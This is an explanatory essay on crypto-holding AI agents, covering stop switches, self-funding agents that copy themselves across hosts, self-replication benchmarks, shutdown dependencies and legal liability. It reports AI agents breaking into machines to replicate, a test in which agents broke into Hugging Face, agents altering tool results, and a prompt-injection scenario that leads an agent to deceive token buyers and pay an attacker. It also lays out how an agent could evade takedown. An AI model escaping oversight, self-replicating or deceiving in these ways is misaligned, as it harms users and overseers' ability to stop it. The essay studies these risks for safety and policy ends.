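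The third worry is that nobody can easily prove that an agent has shut down for good. Attestation can show that a program is running on a particular machine, but no hardware can attest that no other copy exists elsewhere. Even if every copy has stopped, someone may have kept the encrypted disk, and a key service may issue the key to a new machine. A contract account allows a narrower proof that an ordinary account with a sealed key does not. Once the owner revokes the agent's key, anyone can see on the ledger that the agent can no longer spend from the contract account, even if it is still running.

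The evidence for these worries is thin. In the sections on liability and on stopping agents, Hu and colleagues quote only six of the 13 interviewees. Those six may have been the most articulate, or the others may have had less to say about losing control.

### The stop-switch dilemma

Hu and colleagues' central argument goes roughly like this:

1. People trust a sealed agent because no person can interfere with it.
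2. Anyone who holds a stop switch can interfere, so users have to trust that person again.
3. Without a switch, nobody can step in when the model makes a mistake.
4. Language models do make mistakes, and strangers can mislead them by planting false memories.
5. The builder therefore has to ask users to trust either a person or the model.

The second step treats all interference as equally bad. Suppose investors fear that a developer will sell the agent's tokens. A developer who can stop the program but can't use its key can't make that sale. The developer could still do damage, say by selling their own tokens and then switching the agent off, or by demanding money to keep it on. But investors would be trusting the developer with much less than if the developer held the key.

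The conclusion also leaves out fixed rules. A contract that caps spending at $200 a day limits losses from the model's mistakes without giving anyone discretion over the money. Users have to trust whoever wrote the contract, but they can read it before depositing anything. Such rules work only against mistakes that somebody anticipated, so they reduce but don't eliminate the need for a stop switch.

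The choice of whether to give up control has been less stark for the agents launched so far, because whoever ran the machine could switch it off. Users were therefore trusting that operator from the start, perhaps without knowing who it was.

### The builders' own compromises

One of the cloud developers suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or high-risk actions. Something other than the model would have to decide which actions the counselors see. Lobstar Wilde treated its gift as about $300 worth of tokens, so it would have had no reason to ask for advice. A contract could instead hold every transfer above a certain size, but someone would then have to be available to review transfers even at 3 a.m., which the creator of the social app hoped to avoid.

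That interviewee proposed a group that could co-sign an agent's upgrades or freeze it. Suppose the group has five members, and three must agree to a freeze. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, at least three members are corrupt 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single person with a switch. Too few members are reachable 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for the single person. The group lets users trust people less without having to trust the model more. The real figures would be worse, because five people from one small industry may be bribed by the same party or be unreachable together while travelling to the same conference.

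The Spore.fun developer's answer was the automatic rule that stopped an agent after its market value had fallen for two weeks. Nobody has to make a judgement under this rule, but it doesn't fully avoid the dilemma because traders set the market value. A rich enough trader could stop an agent by pushing the price down, or keep a harmful one running by buying its tokens. The rule also measures popularity, so an agent that made its investors rich by defrauding strangers would pass. A rule that stopped the agent when it lost a tenth of its treasury in a day would more closely track the kind of harm depositors care about.

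All these compromises bring back the people that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. As a character in Hu and Fangting's design fiction complains, every fix "adds a registrar, a notary, a court". This counts against the compromises only if spreading a power among several people is as bad as giving all of it to one owner.

Hu and Rong, who co-wrote the interview study, have since moved towards treating control as a matter of degree. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), they describe a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how strongly the underlying systems resist being overridden or shut down. They write that treating every means of intervention as a weakness is a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

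Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, place committees and shared custody between a single owner and no override. They note that token votes tend to favour the rich and that few people take part. They distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where a known person can't change the system. A group with a freeze switch closes the incapacitation gap, but the accountability gap remains if the group's members are anonymous.

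At least one builder wants a new way to halt the agent in place before the operator loses the existing ones. *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, about the agent whose weights come from its key, treats the operator's remaining ways of halting the agent as necessary for safety. Several planned additions would each remove one of them. For example, an agent that earned its own money would no longer depend on its funder, and sealed or shared custody would reduce the operator's control. Each addition might look acceptable separately, but together they could produce an agent that funds and copies itself and that no single operator can halt. The paper therefore requires a way for people to vote for a pause before the agent is allowed to earn and reproduce.

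### Where builders disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreements are about how existing agents work. The game developer said most of them would "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", and two other participants also saw this as a way to deactivate an agent. The finance manager pointed out that the models aren't on the blockchain and that agents interact with people on centralised platforms. But the Spore.fun developer described an agent that ran entirely in a TEE and posted without human intervention. Hu and colleagues write that such agents can keep running forever as long as they pay for their computing.

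The game developer was probably right about most agents in 2025. Allen and colleagues likewise argue that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since operators may still shut down the models or infrastructure it relies on. TEE_HEE, for example, had a sealed key but needed OpenRouter to produce its posts. But cutting off an agent's model doesn't remove its key. If the key is sealed, the money may be stuck until somebody restores access to the model, and the agent may then carry on as before.

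Sources also conflict on whether Spore.fun's developers could stop their agents. Both of Hu and Rong's 2026 papers say they couldn't. Yet the developer had told Hu and colleagues about the kill switch, and Hu and Rong's earlier case study said the developers could terminate any agent at will. The developer's account deserves more weight because it describes a specific mechanism and makes the project sound less autonomous than its publicity did.

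Later interviews cast similar doubt on claims about trading. Yu and colleagues spoke to core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents and their tokens. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, although their own framework is for trading agents. Of the ten prominent projects studied, only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had authorised the trades. The study covers the period to November 2025, and newer models may trade better.

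## Whether an agent with its own money can become impossible to stop

In every well-documented case so far, somebody could have switched the agent off. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this may soon change, because an agent that earns money can rent machines and start copies of itself on them. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, but their position conflicts less with this argument than it seems to, since they also warn of agents that nobody can shut down.

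### From tool to self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, and that acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It works without real-time supervision, covers its costs without a fixed sponsor, and changes its methods when conditions change. It can also move or copy itself between machines, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut down. It doesn't need to be conscious or to want freedom. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, such as making money.

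They describe four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with accounts and machines that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
| 2 | Hold money, buy services and earn at least what it spends | The host shuts down its machine, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Start copies on other machines and pass on its keys and memory | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
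| 4 | Also test and install changes to its own code and methods | Several organisations acting together, since no single one controls it |

Real agents don't have to reach these levels in order. Spore.fun's agents produced children, which resembles level 3, but they all ran on machines that one company could switch off.

The definition does not require exclusive custody of a key. Qu and colleagues describe three ways for an agent's copies to hold money: each copy has its own wallet, all of them share one with the developer, or each keeps a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the copies' funding by withdrawing the money, so the first profitable agents may well be among the easier ones to stop.

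### How long the money lasts

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting machines and storage, paying blockchain fees, and redoing failed work.

Suppose an agent has $1,000, spends $40 a day and earns $15. It loses $25 a day, so its money lasts

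$1,000 / ($40 − $15) = 40 days.

With no income it would last 25 days. With an income of $40 a day, the balance stops falling and the deadline disappears.

A budget of $40 is realistic for a small agent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) estimate that renting one graphics processor that can run a small open-weight model (one anyone can download) costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day.

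An agent that only breaks even on average will almost surely run out of money eventually, so it needs a surplus. Suppose the agent earns $80 on a random half of its days and nothing on the others. The chance that a run of bad days empties its account is about 19% within one year and 45% within three.

There is little evidence that agents can earn even $40 a day. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects, and a developer who reported making about $200 in a week, or $29 a day before costs, from more than 2,000 machine-written blog posts. An agent selling lookups at a cent each, like those on build or die, would need 4,000 sales a day to make $40.

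Models have improved a lot since that benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 50% success rate might be enough for an agent to support itself, since it usually loses only its fee and some computing when a job fails.

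But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Success rates on ordinary work look lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, 60 times the $40 daily budget in the example. Neither study measured profit, and Qu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark that counts both an agent's earnings and its spending.

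Competition may also keep agents' earnings low. In a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball expects agents to bid down the price of freelance work until it pays only enough to keep them running. He expects many to turn to crime for higher profits. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent launched for a harmless purpose could drift into illegal work if that pays more.

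### When copies outpace removals

At level 3, Qu and colleagues say, persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than people remove old ones:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ is a rate, such as copies per day. Copying by renting machines costs money, so this condition depends on the previous one. Suppose each new copy needs $1,000 to start with. An agent that earns $50 a day and spends $40 can afford one copy every 100 days, and its line of copies grows only if the average copy survives for more than 100 days. An agent that earns only enough to cover its expenses can't afford any copies.

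If the average copy survives for 200 days, the expected number of copies doubles about every 139 days. But if births and removals happen at random at these rates, a line that starts with one agent has a 50% chance of dying out, because people may remove the first agent before it has saved enough to copy itself. The chance of extinction is the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate, or 0.005/0.01. With ten copies at the start, it falls to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

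That last figure assumes that people remove the copies independently. If all ten rent from the same host, or send their prompts to the same model company, that company can shut them all down with one decision. With a 20% chance of that each year, the line has only a 33% chance of lasting five years, however quickly it multiplies. Copies that share a wallet have the same weakness, since a thief who gets the key from one can take all their money. The inequality doesn't account for shared hosts, model companies or wallets.

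It also treats the rates as fixed. After a few removals, hosts know better what to look for, while a level 4 agent changes its behaviour in response. Nobody has measured which side would adapt faster.

### What the copying tests show

Allen and colleagues write that models copying themselves onto outside machines "remains out of reach", citing *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues with 86 tasks. The models tested in *RepliBench* could rent machines from cloud providers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the benchmark tests each skill separately. Failure at some of the skills suggests that a model can't copy itself, but passing every test doesn't prove that it can.

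In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, in 6%. The Claude models copied an open-weight model because they have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs, also excluding refusals. In a separate trial, it copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

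These were easy targets. The researchers built them with a single simple flaw and no defences, told the agent which machine to attack, and supplied the graphics processors. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares such environments to "soft jelly" and says that moving 100 GB across a company's network would be conspicuous. Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets. The researchers call the result an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

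An agent trying to avoid shutdown could not yet do much on cheap hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) summarises an October study in which Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, so a 500-token reply would take 21 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated devices with no access control, the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers treat both results as upper bounds and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

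Agents can now copy themselves onto outside machines, at least when the machines are poorly defended. It remains unproven that an agent can earn money, pay for a machine, set up a copy and keep it running for months. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, but it lasts only until the owner notices. A copy could last longer on a rented machine, but the agent would have to pay for it and perhaps pass an identity check. Air and colleagues tested neither the payment nor the identity check.

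Their tests also measured whether agents could copy themselves, not whether they were inclined to, because the agents were following instructions. They report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at copying in its evaluations, even as scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person could instruct an agent to copy itself.

### Wallets and autonomy

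Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for one that nobody can shut down. They imagine someone deploying one on purpose, or an ordinary service agent escaping its confinement and copying itself.

Their objection to the claim about wallets distinguishes *intelligence autonomy*, which means acting on one's own perception and learning, from *execution autonomy*, which means resisting tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides only automation, because it lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, and programs can also do that through ordinary financial systems. It doesn't make the agent smarter or harder to switch off.

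Qu and colleagues would probably agree with this. At their level 2, the host can disable an agent regardless of its balance. The wallet itself only prevents a funder from stopping the agent by cutting off its money. They argue that an agent can use money to buy machines in several places, which make it harder to stop.

The two groups differ more over what "unstoppable" requires. Qu and colleagues require only that shutdown be difficult for any single actor. An agent with copies at four hosts could meet that standard, but it would not be unstoppable in the stronger sense that Allen and colleagues use, because it would disappear if all four hosts acted. There is decent evidence that someone could soon build the first kind of agent, but no evidence yet of the second. Hu and Rong's spectrum of "infrastructural hardness" describes these differences better than a yes-or-no question does.

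Qu and colleagues also answer the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They say central control affects how common the agents are but not whether they exist. That seems true but proves little, because an agent that its hosts remove after a week is a minor nuisance. They add that even a few agents could do great harm, as early malware did. This is a good reason to prepare, though it assumes those few would last long enough to cause that harm.

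### Who could still act

An agent with money still depends on other people in several ways. Open-weight models and hosting paid in cryptocurrency weaken some of these dependencies much more than others.

| Dependency | Who can act | Effect of open-weight models | Effect of hosting paid in cryptocurrency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Whoever runs each machine | The agent needs a host with a suitable processor | The agent needs no bank, but the host keeps the off switch |
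| Model access | The company that serves the model | The agent can run its own copy, so this control disappears | Little |
| Token issuers | Companies that can freeze their tokens | None | None, if the host wants those tokens |
| Exchanges | Companies that turn tokens into ordinary money | None | The agent needs exchanges much less |
| Network fees | Nobody in particular | None | Slightly more fees to pay |

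Open-weight models make the largest difference to whether an agent can be stopped. Several builders saw cutting off an agent's model as the natural way to deactivate it, but that fails if the agent runs the model itself. The agent then needs a more expensive machine. Air and colleagues put the rent for a larger open-weight model, which needs two high-end processors, at $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. At that rate, the agent with $1,000 and $15 of daily income would last about six to ten days. It can do without a model company only if it uses a small model or earns far more.

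Hosting is therefore the most important dependency. Paying in cryptocurrency may spare an agent some identity checks, but somebody still owns the machine. Private owners also rent out machines through decentralised networks. Allen and colleagues think these networks will probably be cheaper for small jobs such as running a model, but they lack the data to predict when.

A host can act against an agent only if it knows it is hosting one, and Marino and Juels point out that someone selling computing may not realise that the customer is an agent. Suppose an agent has one copy at each of four hosts, and each host has an independent 70% chance of finding its copy in a given week. The chance that they find all four in the same week is only 24%. If any surviving copy can replace the others by the following week, the hosts have to share information to have much chance of stopping the agent.

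Token issuers keep their power under both trends. Nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, as Qu and colleagues write, but the largest issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency, can freeze their tokens inside it. Allen and colleagues note that agents' payments through x402 are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. An agent can hold ether instead, but its price fluctuates. If the price fell by a fifth, the $1,000 reserve would lose $200 and last 32 days instead of 40.

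Exchanges become a weaker control as more sellers accept tokens directly. Marino and Juels add that exchanges in some countries check their customers poorly, so this control can fail even when an agent needs to convert its money.

Network fees add to an agent's expenses but don't give anyone a way to shut it down. An agent with plenty of USDC but no ether may be unable to make a payment unless someone else covers the fee. According to Marino and Juels, blocking its payments altogether would require control of most of the network, which would threaten every other user too.

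### Contracts that outlast the agent

Stopping the agent may not stop the harm. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings however it sees fit and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if people later find the agent and switch it off, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking deposits from new victims.

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives agents three new ways to cause harm. The first is autonomy, which means that nobody may be able to halt or reverse what the agent does. The second is anonymity, which means that investigators may be unable to trace a scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent is behind it. The third is automaticity, which means that a contract pays people as soon as they meet its conditions, so an agent can attract helpers who neither trust it nor know what it is.

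Proposed safeguards include testing agents for such behaviour before giving them wallets, limiting their funds, requiring human co-signatures, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents deploy. A kill switch would help against an agent that makes a mistake, but much less against someone who deliberately builds a harmful agent, because that person can leave the switch out.

Marino and Juels concede that critics might see only familiar blockchain crimes committed by a new culprit, and that public ledgers can help investigators. The crimes do seem familiar, but their speed and scale could be new, since one program can launch and run many schemes at once.

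### Banning agents or registering them

Ball regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable. Some may escape from an AI company, and Ball reports meeting people, some of them well-funded, who intend to release swarms of agents deliberately. Such plans make an attempt likely, but they aren't evidence that the agents would cover their costs once the founders' money ran out.

Ball separates rogue agents, which act against their owners' wishes, from sovereign ones, which no person can unplug. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. They were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have cut the power. An agent that sold a useful service and obeyed the law could be sovereign without being rogue.

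Ball opposes a complete ban because it would shut law-abiding agents out of the legal economy and push them towards crime. He instead proposes a permanent identifier for every agent, so that services could refuse agents that commit crimes, and freeze their assets, while trading with the rest. Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system.

The identifiers would let hosts, issuers and exchanges tell which customers are agents and which agents to refuse, which they can't do now. Agents could still buy from sellers who don't check. Ball also hopes that access to legal work will reward agents for behaving well, but the essay forecasts that such work will earn an agent only enough to cover its computing. If crime earns more, the threat of losing legal work would be a weak deterrent.

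## Who answers in law for an agent that holds its own keys

An identifier like the one Ball proposes would show which agent caused a loss. Victims would also need a person or company to sue, and a regulator would need one to license or fine. Most of the relevant law predates these agents and deals with people who hold cryptocurrency or write software for it.

### Users, exchangers and administrators

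In 2013, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces rules against money laundering, set out which people dealing in virtual currency those rules cover. FinCEN (2013) defines a user as a person who obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger swaps it for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues it as a business and can also withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters, which must register, keep records and file reports. Users have none of these duties. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists the guidance as still current in June 2026.

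An agent that buys a ten-cent dataset from its own wallet is acting as what FinCEN calls a user. Strictly, a user is a person, so the user is presumably whoever runs the agent. An agent that holds the stakes in a bet, by contrast, accepts money from one stranger and sends it to another, which is how FinCEN defines money transmission. Its developer could claim an exemption by arguing that the payment is only part of a larger service, judging the bet. FinCEN says the exemption does not apply when moving money is the only service offered.

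FinCEN's 2019 guidance covers mixers, which pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. It treats someone who runs a mixer as a service as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies the software. It also compares programs on a blockchain to cryptocurrency cash machines. If such a program transmits money, the rules can apply to the program, its owners or operators, or both. Replacing staff with software therefore doesn't remove the duty to register, but if a program has no owner or operator, there is nobody to carry out that duty.

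Regulators concentrate enforcement on businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because these are the businesses they can find. An exchange has an office, a bank account and a licence that can be revoked. In 2020 FinCEN proposed making banks and money services businesses keep records of transactions above $3,000 with self-held wallets and report those above $10,000. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* points out that these businesses would have had to collect details about people who weren't their customers. Even this rule would have put the duty on the intermediary, not the wallet's holder.

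FinCEN (2026) withdrew the 2020 proposal on October 5, together with a 2023 proposal on reporting transactions that involve mixing. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) notes that neither had taken effect, so existing duties are unchanged. Suppose an agent with a sealed key sends $12,000 in ether to a supplier's account at an exchange. Under the 2020 proposal, the exchange would have had to establish who was behind the agent's wallet, and there might have been no good answer. Under existing rules, it has to know the supplier, who is its customer, but has no such general duty to identify the sender.

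### Contracts that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a mixer made of smart contracts on Ethereum. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it in August 2022, and six of its users sued. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) explains that nobody had been able to alter or remove the contracts at issue since 2020. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that unchangeable contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash could not have a property interest in them.

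The plaintiffs challenging the Tornado Cash sanctions lost in the district court but won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on November 26, 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, the court gave "property" its ordinary meaning, something "capable of being owned", and gave no special weight to OFAC's broader definition. The Tornado Cash contracts at issue were not property in this sense because nobody could control them or stop other people from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

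This ruling would probably give a sealed agent little protection. Anyone could use Tornado Cash's contracts, whereas a sealed key is meant to stop everyone else from using it. People also ordinarily own ether, even if nobody can currently spend what is in the agent's wallet, and somebody owns the server. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning seems not to apply where an organisation keeps some control over its network. That would include an agent whose developers can approve upgrades. The closest parallel to Tornado Cash is a contract that an agent deploys and cannot change afterwards, such as the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine.

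### The developers on trial

The appeal court's ruling left prosecutors' power to charge people largely intact, as Reed Smith notes in *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC’s Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

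Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, for an acquittal. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* describes the April 2026 hearing. When Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, the prosecutor said no but suggested that maintaining it could be. In writing, the prosecution stressed that Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it.

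The defence replied that maintaining a legal service for ordinary people doesn't make its developer an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. It relied on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a copyright case the Supreme Court decided in March 2026. The court held that an internet provider that knows its customers infringe copyright is not liable unless it also intends the infringement, which it might show, for example, by encouraging it or tailoring the service to it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that Failla has moved the retrial on the two open charges to April 26, 2027, and has not yet decided the request for acquittal.

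Ordinary banking also figured in the dispute over where to try Roman Storm. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, prosecutors justified holding the trial in New York partly by saying that a cloud service used by Tornado Cash had a Manhattan bank. The defence said that paying for such a service could not count as an act furthering a conspiracy.

A Dutch court was harsher, and in May 2024 it convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design". The court rejected the defence that nobody could intervene in the contracts, on the grounds that the makers had chosen to build them that way. Pertsev appealed.

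A developer deciding whether to keep control of an agent could draw conflicting lessons from the two prosecutions. The American prosecutor's distinction favours someone who launches a program and walks away, while the Dutch court held the makers responsible for making intervention impossible. US policy has also softened. Crypto Valley Journal quotes Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, as saying that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime. Galeotti added that the department would not authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised protocols that merely automate transactions between users.

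An agent that makes choices may not qualify for that promise. Users decided to move money through Tornado Cash, but if an agent decides to launder money, the developer may have no user to blame. Serious criminal charges usually require knowledge or intent, though, and a developer surprised by the agent's actions has neither. If the developer later learns about the laundering and keeps taking a share of the agent's income, the developer would resemble Storm as the prosecutors describe him.

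### When the agent is the victim

Criminal law may also give an agent's owner less help than expected. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* relays a CoinDesk report on Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about $25 million from Ethereum trading bots in 12 seconds in April 2023. They used eight bait transactions to make the bots buy tokens, then replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. On November 16, 2026, a federal judge acquitted them of wire fraud because the prosecution had not proved a material false statement. The judge reasoned that placing a transaction in Ethereum's public queue is not a promise to include it in a block.

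An attacker who only baits a trading agent with orders that never go through may be hard to convict of fraud, because they may not have made a false statement. That reasoning wouldn't necessarily protect an attacker who sends an agent a forged invoice, which is a false statement.

### A loss of $200,000

Suppose a developer in California launches an agent with a sealed key and no stop switch. Three funders provide $50,000 in return for a share of the profits. The agent rents a machine, queries a commercial model and sells a token. An attacker's web page causes the model to promise buyers that they can redeem each token for a dollar, and then to send the attacker the proceeds. Two hundred buyers lose $1,000 each before the host notices and switches off the machine. The agent's wallet still holds the original $50,000, with $30,000 in USDC and $20,000 in ether.

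The attacker is liable but anonymous, so the buyers turn to the developer. For a negligence claim, they must show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused their loss. This is harder for purely financial losses than for injuries, and the buyers would probably also sue over the false promise. Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used the AI can't defend themselves by saying that it acted by itself. The developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, but would struggle to call this attack unforeseeable after so many published attacks on agents with wallets.

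If the developer has given up control and nobody can stop the agent, it is hard to blame the developer for failing to do so. The buyers would instead say that the developer was careless to launch the agent with no way of stopping it.

American courts sometimes test such a claim with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

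B < P × L.

Suppose that a loss like this one has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and that a freeze switch would prevent four out of five such losses. The switch would then save, on average,

0.05 × $200,000 × 0.8 = $8,000 a year.

If writing and auditing the switch costs $3,000, leaving it out looks negligent. The developer could reply that the burden also includes losing the independence that customers wanted. This is a serious argument for an agent that holds bets, since a well-timed freeze could help the losing side. It is weaker here, because a switch that only froze payments would not have let the developer take anybody's money.

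Regulators have already acted against people who hoped to escape the law by handing over control. The founders of the trading platform bZeroX transferred it to Ooki DAO, an organisation run by token votes, and told their community that this would make it enforcement-proof. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission imposed a $250,000 penalty on the founders and their company. In 2023 it also won a default judgment against the DAO, so the DAO's best arguments went untested.

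A developer who gives up control therefore probably reduces the risk of liability for later events, such as running an unregistered business. But the launch is still the developer's own act, and it is harder to defend if the agent has no stop switch.

The host is a less promising defendant, and matters more for stopping a loss than for paying for it. It rented out a machine whose memory it was not supposed to be able to read, and had no obvious reason to suspect fraud. *Cox* concerned copyright, but a host would surely cite it to argue that even knowing about a customer's wrongdoing is not enough to make it liable. Its position would be worse if it had ignored a court order to switch off the machine.

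The model provider has more money but little connection to the buyers. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If the developer paid $300 a month, it could recover at most $3,600 under such a cap. The cap wouldn't bind the buyers, because they never signed the contract, but they would first have to persuade a court that the provider owed them a duty of care.

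The funders may face more liability than they expect. Shareholders in a company normally risk only what they invested, but here nobody set up a company. People who carry on a business together for profit can be general partners, each personally liable for all its debts. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim against Lido DAO proceed on this theory, finding it plausible that three of its large investors were partners. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether they actually were. A funder who only gave money would be safer than one who shared profits and voted on the agent's plans.

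A court can decide who owns the $50,000 in the wallet, but it can't produce the signature needed to move it, and ordering the developer to pay from a wallet they can't use achieves nothing. If Circle froze the USDC and issued replacement tokens to the buyers, they would recover $30,000, or 15% of their loss, and would have to get the other $170,000 from people rather than from the wallet.

### Requiring a way back in

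A law could require every agent with money to have a recovery path, such as a group that can freeze its spending. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar rule that makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not paying invoices or trading tokens. A sealed agent that decided on consumer loans would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Act, while the token seller in the example would probably fall outside this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027.

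One objection is that a person who can stop an agent can be sued for not stopping it. If the law punishes people for keeping control but not for giving it up, sensible developers will give it up. A statute could protect people who hold only a freeze power and use it in good faith. Money transmission rules should be less of an obstacle, since someone who can only block payments neither accepts nor transmits money.

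### Registers and deposits

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global register that sorts agents into four levels of risk. Agents at the top level would be banned, high-risk agents would face audits and continuous monitoring, and the lowest-risk agents would certify themselves. The proposal classes financial management as high-risk and personal assistants as lowest-risk, so it is unclear where an assistant that pays its owner's bills belongs.

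Registration also works only if somebody checks it. An agent can create a new address in seconds, and US policy has moved away from identifying the holders of such addresses. Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* reports that the Treasury told Congress in March 2026 it recommended no new restrictions on mixers that don't hold their users' money. Hosts and exchanges could still require a registered identity, but doing so would turn away paying customers.

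A register identifies a defendant but doesn't ensure that the defendant can pay, so Chaffer and colleagues want compulsory insurance. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, and nobody knows that. If 0.3% of agents caused a $200,000 loss each year, cover would cost $600 per agent before expenses, but if only 0.0003% did, it would cost 60 cents.

Hua and colleagues' deposit scheme avoids this problem by fixing the payout in advance. A user who thinks an agent has broken a promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to hand over the signed record of what the agent did. If the record is missing or altered, the user wins. The signed record matters because agents' own accounts can be unreliable. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered what their tools returned in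 about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

The scheme would still not have paid the token buyers, because only someone registered for a session with the agent can claim, and they were not. The deposit can also run out. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, a reserve of 1 ether backs payouts of 0.1 ether each, so it covers ten claims, and the eleventh has to wait until more money is added.

Users could also trick an agent to collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when users try to make it break them. But if one message in 482 succeeded, as in the first Freysa contest, a $300 payout would earn users about 62 cents per attempt on average, and many messages cost less than that to send.

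### Companies, trusts and legal persons

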